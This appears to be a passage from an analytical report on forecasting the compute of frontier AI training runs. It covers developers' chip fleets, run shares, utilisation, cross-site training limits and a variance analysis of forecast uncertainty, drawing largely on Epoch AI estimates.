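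Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. That is equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for a little over three months. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would provide 8.9e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 FLOP implies an average utilisation of 56%. This is hard to believe for a run with a lot of RL, unless xAI used 8-bit numbers. If half of the hours went to pretraining at 40% utilisation and half to RL at 12%, the total would be only 2.3e26 FLOP. Epoch AI warns that both the hours and the FLOP come largely from vague statements by xAI, and an error of a factor of two in either wouldn't be surprising.

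### Experiments, failed attempts and the law

Most analysts leave out experiments and failed attempts, which can cost far more than the run itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) define a final run as the pretraining and post-training of one model. By this definition, final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The share was about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

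Which of two models used more compute can depend on what counts as part of the run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* compares only final runs. With experiments included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

For legal purposes, the European Commission counts more compute towards a model's training than Epoch AI does, but it doesn't count all research compute. Its guidelines cover compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. By that wording, RL should count because it changes the parameters, while a failed attempt probably doesn't count if the developer discards its parameters. The total is cumulative, so a developer can't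 stay below 1e25 FLOP by splitting training into stages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

A forecaster who wants to know which models will cross a legal threshold should therefore add the compute used to generate synthetic data to a figure like Dean's. In his budget for 2026, this raises the chip time by half. The number of operations rises by less, because his figures for 2024 imply a utilisation of only about 16% for generating synthetic data. At that utilisation, and with his separate values for pretraining and post-training, the total that counts towards the threshold would be about 30% higher than the training run alone.

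## The share of world compute that one run receives

Forecasters estimate how many chips work on one run by multiplying the world fleet by the lab share (one developer's part of the fleet) and the run share (the part of that developer's compute used by the run while it is underway). Epoch AI's 2024 analysis puts the product of the two shares at 26%, and Dean puts it at about 5%. The two percentages refer to different totals, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. Most of that gap comes from differences in the run share.

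### What each forecast assumes

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* starts from the power of AI data centres in the United States. The company with the most compute might have 33% of that power in 2030, and when a large run begins it might give the run as much as 80% of its capacity:

33% × 80% = 26%.

The largest run would get about 8 of the 30 gigawatts available for AI. Epoch AI puts the combined share at 16% to 40%.

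Dean starts from the world fleet. The leading company in his scenario numbers its models from Agent-0 to Agent-4, and his assumptions for each run give these shares:

| Run | World fleet | Lab share | Run share | Part of the world fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0, October 2024 to May 2025 | 10M H100e | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1, July 2025 to February 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2, April 2026 to March 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
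| Agent-3, March to August 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4, August to December 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

Dean allocates 40% of the company's compute to training in 2026 and 30% in early 2027. The 36% for Agent-2 seems to be the average of these, weighted by his fleet sizes. The run's share of the company's compute then falls because the company puts most of its new chips into research experiments and other internal work. Its share of world compute therefore peaks at 5%, even though the company's share keeps rising.

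Epoch AI's figure is a share of American power, so comparing the two forecasts requires converting it to a share of world AI capacity. Epoch AI assumed in its work with EPRI that the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, but its estimate of where chips have gone since 2022 suggests about 70%. A company with 33% of the American total would then have 17–23% of the world's, ignoring any data centres it has abroad. Dean's leading company has 14% during the Agent-2 run and 20% by the end of 2027. The lab shares in the two forecasts are therefore roughly similar, but the run share is 80% in one and 36% in the other.

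Nesov's forecast uses neither share, and he objects that the fraction of world compute in one run isn't a meaningful input, but his figures still imply a value for it. A run of 5e28 FLOP in 3.5 months at 40% utilisation needs about 14 million H100e at 16-bit speed, which is 14% of the fleet Dean expects at the end of 2027 and a smaller part of the late 2028 fleet.

### Owners and users

The 33% in Epoch AI's forecast is Google's share of the world's AI chips at the beginning of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Google had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100e, out of a world total between 1.5 and 3.5 million. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 750,000 and 2.3 million, which gives 33%. Much of the uncertainty about Google's total comes from its TPUs. An analyst firm had estimated how many Google received, but nobody outside the company knew the split between the fast version and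 the efficient one.

A bigger problem is that this share measures ownership. Google rents many of its chips to other companies and uses others for search and advertising, so its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can't use them all. By the end of 2025, Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but DeepMind probably used only about 10%.

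A table of compute owners would instead understate how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, showing them with almost nothing. Most of that compute belongs to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI, before SpaceX bought it, as the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of its compute.

Renting can also change a developer's share without changing the world's total compute. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone would add almost a quarter to Anthropic's end-2025 compute and take away more than 40% of xAI's. A forecaster who extends each developer's past growth will miss deals like this.

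### The fleets of five developers

Public estimates of how much compute the largest American developers use have been available since September 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts all the compute a developer has for research, training and serving, whether it owns or rents the chips. The last column compares each fleet with the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, a figure that assumes installation takes one quarter.

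| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of 16M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59M–0.79M | 4% |

If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100e were running and OpenAI had almost 15% of them, so Epoch AI gives OpenAI's share as 10–15%. The five together had about 38% of the 16 million. With the two-quarter delay, their share would be around 45%, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer of their own chips running.

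Dean's 9% for late 2025 is consistent with the 15% share because his world fleet is closer to a count of all chips made. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e are 8.7% of the 20 million sold by the end of that year. Dean expected the leading company to have about 1.6 million during the Agent-1 run, which is very close to OpenAI's total. Multiplying the 15% by the number of chips sold would give 3 million, which is too high by a factor of 1.7.

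Dean's estimate for the Agent-2 run requires the leading company to have an average of 5.3 million H100e between April 2026 and March 2027. OpenAI's fleet would average that many if it grew fourfold a year from 1.74 million, or 4.2 million if it grew threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its computing budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the company's computing power will more than triple because chips are getting cheaper. Dean's lab share therefore still looks reasonable.

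The estimates for the other developers are based on very different evidence. The estimate for xAI is the most certain, because SpaceX has published the number of chips in xAI's Colossus data centres. These data centres held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and xAI probably rented or owned about 60,000 more elsewhere.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on an OpenAI investor memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, a figure OpenAI had a motive to understate. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest ones, so the estimate uses a blended average of 865 H100e per megawatt. The result fits what is known about Amazon's sites. One campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e, and another in Mississippi may have added 200,000. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on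 computing as OpenAI in 2025, whereas the memo puts its power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of this difference, as could a fleet that grew mostly at the end of the year.

DeepMind's fleet is harder to estimate because Google doesn't publish it. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies, so the calculation gives DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

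0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

That leaves 1.58 million H100e. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesses. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone take about 40% of Google's compute. If so, adding consumer products could push DeepMind's share above half.

Meta has a similar division. Large AI models choose the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and help to sell over $200 billion of advertising a year. Epoch AI estimates that the AI lab has 52% of Meta's running chips, with an interval from 33% to 81%, and calls the figure rough. Dean had assumed a share of about 30% at both Google and Meta at the end of 2024, and expects 90% at Google and 80% at Meta by the end of 2027. No published evidence shows a shift that large so far. Alphabet expects just over half of its AI compute to serve the cloud business in 2026, about the same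 share as in 2025.

### OpenAI's fleet, estimated twice

OpenAI is the only developer whose fleet outsiders can estimate by two fairly independent methods, one based on power capacity and the other on cloud spending. The company has said that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Reporters have published what it paid for cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

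Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from power, so its estimate depends on what the gigawatts include. It assigns a 90% probability that they cover the chips, servers and networking but not the cooling. If they also cover cooling and other overhead, the fleet was smaller, perhaps just over 1 million H100e.

Computing power per gigawatt depends on the generation of the chips, since a GB200 does about 1.75 times as much per watt as an H100. If OpenAI had filled the 1.3 gigawatts it added in 2025 entirely with H100s, it would have ended the year with about 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with nearly 2 million if it had used only GB200s. Since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier. Assuming a longer delay means more older chips and less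 total computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

Spending needs a different conversion. A year's bill shows the average fleet, while the estimate is for 31 December, so the analyst first has to work out how fast the company was spending at that moment:

fleet = yearly spending rate at the end of the year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours).

If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly from one year to the next, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e from the spending data, which at that rate of spending implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

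| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74M (1.24M–2.17M) | 4.5x |
| Spending | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64M (1.14M–2.41M) | 3.2x |

The two methods agree to within 6% for 2025 but differ by about a third for 2024, partly because of rounding. OpenAI gave its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, which can shift the 2024 figure of 0.6 GW by up to 8% and the 2025 figure of 1.9 GW by less than 3%.

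The spending estimate for 2024 also depends on how spending grew within each year. If spending grew smoothly, it reached a rate of about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024. If most of the growth came late in 2025, that rate was lower and the fleet was smaller. The price was uncertain too, because the rent for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. A spending rate 15% lower and a price 13% higher would together close the gap between the spending and power estimates. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for the dates in question.

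Estimates of how fast OpenAI's compute grew in 2025 depend on the figure used for the end of 2024. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew one and a half times as fast as that stock by the power estimates, but barely faster than it by the spending estimates. Dean's own figure for the end of 2024, 460,000 H100e, lies between the power and spending estimates. Growth from that figure to the power estimate for 2025 would be 3.8x.

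### Models that cloud partners serve

Customers can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which runs them on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's fleet and estimates that including them might add up to about 25% to it. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from this business until 2026, and has received none since a new agreement in April 2026.

Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve its models, books all the revenue and passes part of it on. The table therefore counts these chips in Anthropic's fleet, though they probably made up only about 10% of its compute in 2025. A like-for-like comparison would require adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total or subtracting that 10% from Anthropic's.

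When forecasting a training run, it is better to leave out compute that the developer can't move to training. Including it doesn't change the forecast if the lab share and the run share both count it. For example, counting Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's fleet from 1.74 million H100e to 2.2 million. A run on 600,000 H100e would then take 27% of the fleet instead of 34%, but the product of lab share and run share would be the same. Including the chips causes an error only if the lab share counts them and the run share comes from a source that leaves them out.

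### The argument for 80%

Epoch AI's argument for the high run share in its forecast starts from the assumption that a developer should spend about as much compute on serving a model as on training it. Suppose that training the model of 2029 takes one unit of compute, and serving it in 2030 takes another. If training compute grows fourfold a year, training the next model in 2030 takes four units. The developer then uses five units in 2030, and 80% of that compute goes to training.

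With a growth factor of g, training gets

g ÷ (g + 1)

of the total. This is 75% if training compute triples each year, 67% if it doubles and 50% if it stays the same. The 80% therefore depends on the same fast growth that the forecast is supposed to test. (In its appendix, Epoch AI divides the compute of 2030 into one quarter for serving and three quarters for training. That makes 75%, and training would then have grown only threefold.)

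OpenAI's accounts don't fit the argument well. Its fleet grew three- to fivefold in 2025, so research and training should have received at least 75% of its compute. According to Epoch AI, they received about half, or roughly $8 billion. With fourfold growth, the argument gives 50% only if serving last year's model takes four times as much compute as training it did.

The argument also leaves out experiments and the possibility of training several models at once. Epoch AI, working with EPRI in 2025, found that training, experiments and serving each used about a third of AI power. If a single run got all the compute for training, its share would be 33%, close to Dean's 36%. A single model's share is usually smaller. Denain and Wu put final runs at about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 (see the section on training length). If research took half of the company's compute that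 year, all its final runs together averaged about 5% of the total, and even if research took all of it, they averaged only about 10%.

The 5–10% is an average over a year, but the run share applies only while a run lasts. A three-month run that accounted for all of the 5–10% would have used 20–40% of the fleet during those months, assuming the fleet stayed the same size. Dean's 36% is within that range, but his Agent-2 run keeps its share for a whole year, so it uses several times the share of a year's compute that all of OpenAI's final runs used in 2024.

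Dean's description of 2024 shows how easy it is to confuse an average over the year with an average over a training run. Dean assigns training 40% of OpenAI's compute for the year, an average of 100,000 out of 250,000 H100s. He considers this consistent with pretraining on 100,000 H100s for four months and RL on the same number for two and a half. The pretraining run would use 40% of the average fleet while it lasted, but pretraining and RL together would use only 22% of the year's compute, because they would occupy those chips for just six and a half months. Failed attempts and smaller models might account for the rest of the training budget, but they wouldn't add to the size of the largest run.

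### Run shares in practice

A few real runs allow a direct estimate. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025. Its AI lab had about 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta had said it would use to train frontier models. Epoch AI suggests that Meta may never have used the whole cluster for one run.

xAI seems to have concentrated its compute much more. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, and the company had roughly 230,000 H100e in early 2025. If the training took three months, it used about half of the fleet, and if it took six, about a quarter. Both shares are as rough as the estimate of the hours.

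| Run | Chips on the run | Developer's fleet | Run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 H100s | 248,000 H100e | 13% |
| OpenAI's largest run of 2024, as Dean describes it | 100,000 H100s | 250,000 H100s on average | 40% |
| Grok 4 | 55,000–110,000 H100s | about 230,000 H100e | 25–50% |
| Agent-2, Dean's forecast | 1.9M H100e | 5.3M H100e | 36% |

None of these shares comes near 80%. The sample is tiny and includes Behemoth, which Meta never released, but nearly all of the shares fall between 15% and 50%.

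The share can also fall while the fleet grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. OpenAI's fleet grew at least threefold during 2025, so an analyst who multiplied fleet size by a constant run share would have expected a much larger training run. When a smaller run with better methods produces a better product, developers have a reason to use the remaining chips for something else.

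The strongest argument for a high run share is that a company can use a new cluster for training first and for serving later, as Epoch AI points out. When a fleet's computing power grows fourfold in a year, half of it is less than six months old. A developer could therefore give one run a 50% share by using everything it had received in the last six months, while continuing to serve existing customers on the older chips. Reaching 80% would require all the chips from the past fourteen months. That is possible, but the developer would have to give up most of its experiments and any growth in its number of users during the run.

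### Chips that can work together

A run also needs chips with fast connections between them. A developer can serve customers from anywhere and run experiments on small clusters, but the chips in a pretraining run have to combine their results after every batch of data. The total number of chips in a developer's data centres can therefore be higher than the number one run can use. This is why Dean estimates that OpenAI's largest run of 2024 used at most about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI rented from at least three cloud companies, and he thought the connections between their sites were probably not good enough for a larger run.

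A run at a single site can use at most that site's share of the developer's compute. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus had about 39% of Anthropic's compute, and each of the two Colossus sites had a little over 40% of xAI's. OpenAI's compute was less concentrated. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was smaller than the Indiana campus, so it had at most about a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

This limit has been tightening for the fastest-growing developers. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3x a year) since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's total power grew about 3x a year. If both trends continued, the largest site would fall from a quarter of OpenAI's total power to about an eighth in a little under three years.

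A training run spread across several sites is not limited by the capacity of any one site. Each site holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of every batch, and the sites exchange their proposed changes to the parameters once the batch is finished. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, this way. Long distances between sites and limited cable capacity can slow the exchange.

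Distance turns out to matter little. Epoch AI considers a loop of fibre 11,000 kilometres long that connects the main data-centre regions of the United States. Light needs about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each exchange takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A run of 300 days has time for

300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million exchanges.

With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on more than 1e16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6e31 FLOP. That is 300 times the size of the run in the 2030 forecast.

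Cable capacity is a more serious constraint. A model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each has to send about 2.6e14 bits per exchange. One of the best switches of 2024, which carries 51.2 trillion bits a second, would need 5 seconds for this, and the largest run that fits into 300 days would be only 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches side by side, and switches keep improving. Epoch AI expects links between sites to be roughly 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, which would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. These links would cost little compared with the chips. An undersea cable across the Atlantic that carries 200 trillion bits a second cost $165 million, so twenty of them, enough for the lower end of the range, would cost $3.3 billion, though cables on land may cost a different amount.

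If these estimates are right, a developer that builds the links can use its whole fleet for one run. Epoch AI expects a single site to offer 2 to 5 gigawatts in 2030, compared with about 10 gigawatts across all the leading company's sites. A run at one site could then use 20–50% of the company's compute, so the 80% in the forecast would require more than one site. Dean expects developers to spread their largest runs over two or three data centres.

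Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites, because most of its chips generate text and only need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. But every extra site with a copy is another place where someone could steal the model. In Dean's scenario, this risk is part of why the company doesn't expand its training in 2027 and why the run share falls to 20%.

### How far the share can rise

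Developers can outgrow the world's chip supply only until they have no share left to gain, and Epoch AI illustrates how soon that could happen with OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose that the two together have 20% of the world's running compute and that their fleets grow fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%,

which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. It doubles in roughly two and a half years, and after five and a half the two companies would be using every AI chip in the world.

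The starting point is realistic, since the two companies' fleets in the table above make up 18% of the 16 million H100e, or 24% if only 12 million were running. The date is much less certain because it depends on the ratio of two growth rates. The world's additions have recently grown about 2.5x a year. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two companies still grew fourfold a year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in three years. If they grew only 3.2x a year, as the spending data suggest for OpenAI in 2025, and the world's total tripled each year, the same rise would take more than twenty years.

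Faster growth seems more likely for now. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low tens of gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would have grown 2.5x a year for two years, and its compute would have grown faster. Other developers are competing for the same chips. If all five companies in the table increased their shares of world compute by a third each year, their combined share would double from 38% in about two and a half years, by the middle of 2028.

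They would have difficulty well before reaching 80%. Other companies hold much of the world's compute under multi-year contracts, and Google and Meta earn too much from advertising to give up the chips that support it. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026 and attributes the rise mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. They can buy out other users, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this becomes more expensive as the remaining users are those who value the chips most.

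In Dean's forecast, each company stays far below the limit for a single company, but the group comes much closer to its own limit. By the end of 2027, Dean gives OpenAI 20% of the world's compute, Google's AI lab 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's lab 6%, for a total of 65%, up from 21% three years earlier. (His ownership figures give xAI only 9%, although he assumes that it uses only the compute it owns.)

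The rising share accounts for a large part of the growth he forecasts. The leading company's compute grows 3.4x a year because the world fleet grows 2.25x and the company's share of it grows 1.5x. When the share stops rising, growth falls to 2.25x a year unless the world produces chips faster. A company could postpone the slowdown by giving each run a larger part of its fleet, but raising that part from 36% to 80% would multiply the run's compute by only 2.2, less than one year of growth at the earlier rate.

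Producing chips fast enough to replace the lost growth would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers have no share left to gain, that spending would have to more than double every year to keep computing power growing fourfold a year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

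## Which quantities move the estimate most

The size of a training run is estimated by multiplying factors such as the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run, so a 10% increase in any factor raises the estimate by 10%. The factors that matter most are therefore the ones analysts know least precisely. Utilisation in a large pretraining run is usually between 30% and 50%, so it can change the estimate by a factor of about 1.7. The share of its compute that a developer gives to one run could be 15% or 80%, which changes the estimate by a factor of more than five.

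The 10% rule doesn't apply to inputs that affect a factor only indirectly. Growth rates have a larger effect because they compound. If chip output grows 55% a year instead of 50%, the rate is only 10% higher, but output after six years is 22% higher. An input that only shifts an average has a much smaller effect. When Epoch AI raised the assumed share of Anthropic's power used by Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80%, its estimate of the company's fleet fell by just 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The drop was small because a Trainium2 does about three-quarters as much computing per watt as the company's other chips.

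### Comparing ranges with logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln(world fleet) + ln(lab share) + ln(run share) + ln P + ln U + ln T.

If the uncertainties in these terms are independent, their variances add. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) Let R be the high end of an input's range divided by the low end. If all the ranges are equally likely to contain the true value, and the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, each input's variance is proportional to (ln R)². Its share of the total variance is therefore

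(ln R)² ÷ the sum of (ln R)² for all inputs,

and the range for the whole run follows from

ln R(total) = √(the sum of (ln R)² for all inputs).

Suppose one input is uncertain by a factor of 4 and another by a factor of 2. Since ln 4 is twice ln 2, the first input contributes four times as much variance as the second, or 80% of the total. Together they make the result uncertain by a factor of 4.7.

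Multiplying the two ranges would give a factor of 8, which is too wide, because the result reaches the bottom of that range only if both inputs are at their low ends. With 80% ranges, each input has a 10% chance of falling below its low end. If the inputs are independent, two will both do so 1% of the time, and five will all do so once in 100,000 times. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends therefore gives two very unlikely extremes.

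The method works only if the ranges have the same confidence level. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives 80% ranges, but its later estimates of developers' fleets give 90% ranges. Multiplying ln R by 0.78 converts a 90% range to an 80% one. This narrows the range for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 from a factor of 1.75 to about 1.55.

### Six years ahead

The table applies the method to a 2024 forecast for 2030. The ranges are Epoch AI's, mostly from its 2024 analysis, but the last three columns are new calculations from those ranges. The percentages are approximate because the utilisation range is what Epoch AI considers typical, and precision has two possible values rather than a range.

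| Quantity | Range | R | (ln R)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of chip output | 30–100% a year for six years | 13 | 6.7 | 58% |
| Training length | 2–9 months | 4.5 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Lab share | 10–40% | 4 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Precision | 16 or 8 bits | 2 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2% |
| All five together | | 30 | 11.6 | 100% |

Multiplying the five values of R would give a factor of about 800, but the combined range is a factor of 30. Over half of the variance comes from the growth of chip output. Learning that growth figure would shrink the range from 30 to 9, while learning the exact utilisation of the 2030 run would shrink it only to 29.

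The 58% of the variance attributed to output growth is probably somewhat too high. Chip output in 2030 varies by a factor of 13, but the world fleet also includes chips made in earlier years. If chips improve by 44% a year, as Epoch AI assumes, the fleet's computing power would vary by a factor of about 10, and output growth would account for 51% of the variance.

A larger limitation is that the calculation assumes growth is either fast or slow for all six years. If each year's growth varied independently between 30% and 100%, fast and slow years would partly cancel out. Output in 2030 would then be uncertain by a factor of only 2.9, and growth would account for 18% of the variance. Persistent fast or slow growth is probably closer to the truth, because a new packaging plant or a memory shortage affects output for several years.

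The table also leaves out how fast chips improve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 1.3x to 1.6x a year for growth in the speed of leading chips, which includes possible gains from shorter number formats. Over six years, the two ends of this range differ by a factor of 3.5. If chip improvement replaced the precision row, it would contribute about 12% of the variance and still rank behind length and lab share.

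Run share is the most important omission. Epoch AI used a single value, 80%, while most real runs with usable data had shares of 15–50%. A range of 15% to 80% has an R of 5.3, which puts run share in second place, ahead of length and lab share. If 80% is considered unrealistic and the range stops at 50%, R falls to 3.3 and run share drops to fourth.

### Shorter horizons

The uncertainty from output growth increases quickly with time. Between growth of 30% and 100% a year, output differs by a factor of 1.54 after one year and 1.54^t after t years, so

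(ln R)² ≈ 0.19 × t².

The other ranges do not widen automatically in this way. Keeping them fixed, and giving run share its range of 15% to 80%, changes the order as follows:

| Quantity | Share of variance, six years ahead | Four years ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of chip output | 46% | 28% | 2% |
| Run share | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| Training length | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| Lab share | 13% | 18% | 24% |
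| Precision | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Utilisation | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Range for the run | factor of 45 | factor of 26 | factor of 17 |

Growth in chip output becomes the largest source of uncertainty only after about four years. Someone forecasting at the end of 2026 how large the biggest training run of 2030 will be therefore has about as much reason to study how developers divide up their chips as to study chip factories. Sales data have also narrowed the range for output growth. Epoch AI found that sales of computing power grew 2.5x a year. If chips improve by 44% a year, that implies output growth of about 74% a year, which is in the upper half of the original range.

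A factor of 17 is too wide a range for one year ahead, because the forecaster can start from OpenAI's own fleet instead of the world fleet. OpenAI's fleet is known to within a factor of about 1.55. If it grows 2.5x to 4.5x in the next year, which covers both its recent growth and its plans, the uncertainty in growth adds a factor of 1.8. Replacing world output and lab share with these two ranges narrows the range for the run to a factor of 12. Run share and training length then account for 80% of the variance, so better estimates of the fleet would hardly narrow the range further.

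Forecasters who extend the trend in training compute, instead of building up the run from its parts, have a similar problem with their starting point. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. After one year, forecasts using the low and high rates differ by a factor of 1.5. The estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, could easily be off by a factor of two either way, so its high end is four times its low end. Uncertainty about the starting point would therefore account for over 90% of the variance in a one-year forecast, and uncertainty about growth would become the larger source only in the fourth year.

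### When the forecast starts from money

A forecast based on spending needs a range for one developer's investment, which can be wider than any range in the tables. For example, to project how many models will exceed compute thresholds, Epoch AI (2025) calculates the size of the largest run from investment, price-performance and training length, then estimates how many other models will be close to that size.

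Epoch AI tested the projection by moving one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value. It reports that investment in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and training length. It isn't clear where the 300 comes from, since the clusters in its 2030 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $1 trillion, a factor of 33. Even 33 gives a (ln R)² of 12.3, more than the five inputs in the 2030 table combined. The scenarios are meant as plausible extremes, so they may be wider than an 80% range. They also include the possibility that investors lose interest, which the supply-based analysis of 2024 left open.

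The ranking also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Epoch AI's results for the number of models above 1e26 FLOP depended less on investment than on the total number of models and how compute is distributed among them. The number of models close in size to the largest run mattered a great deal at first but much less by 2030. By then 1e26 FLOP will be far below the largest runs, so most models above it won't be close to the largest in size. A regulator with a fixed threshold therefore needs an accurate forecast of the largest run less over time.

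### Inputs that depend on each other

The calculations so far treat the inputs as independent. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the sum of the squared logarithms gains an extra term:

2 × ρ × ln R₁ × ln R₂.

A positive correlation widens the range for the run, because both inputs tend to be high or low together. A negative one narrows it.

Chips and time can substitute for each other. For a run of 2e29 FLOP, Epoch AI calculates that a developer would need about 16 million H100 equivalents for six months or 30 million for three. A developer short of chips may therefore train for longer to make up part of the shortage. On this reasoning, chip output and training length should be negatively correlated.

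Epoch AI calculated its ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for all the inputs many times and working out the largest training run for each set. The simulation uses a correlation of +0.5 between training length and the growth of GPU production. Epoch AI explains that developers will want to train for longer if chip manufacturing is a tight constraint. But tight manufacturing means slow growth, so this reasoning implies a negative correlation. The correlation between training length and the growth of data-centre power has the same problem.

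The sign of the correlation matters a lot. The 30-fold range from the 2030 table widens to 51-fold with a correlation of +0.5 and narrows to 16-fold with −0.5. Epoch AI's published range for the largest run that chip production would allow is 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, a factor of 50. This suggests that the simulation used the positive sign and that the published range is too wide if the explanation is right. The evidence is weak, though, because the simulation has other inputs, including the rate at which chips improve. Epoch AI gives that rate a correlation of −0.7 with training length, since developers have less reason to finish quickly when chips improve slowly.

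The correlation could also be positive, because more optimistic investors may both pay for more chip factories and accept longer, more expensive runs. Epoch AI reasons similarly about chips and power. It uses a correlation of +0.5 between their growth rates because whoever invests heavily in GPUs will also invest in electricity.

Cluster size also depends on the date, because larger data centres take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A forecaster can't combine a cluster size from the high end of the range with an early date unless construction is already under way.

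Adding up the resources that a combination of assumptions would require can show that it is impossible. Epoch AI did this for its 2025 projection, in which a year's models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run. An early version needed so much power that Epoch AI cut the investment in its most aggressive scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Even after that cut, training in this scenario would need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while the forecasts Epoch AI consulted centre on about 100 gigawatts for all AI. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely, so the high end for investment probably deserves less weight than the range alone implies.

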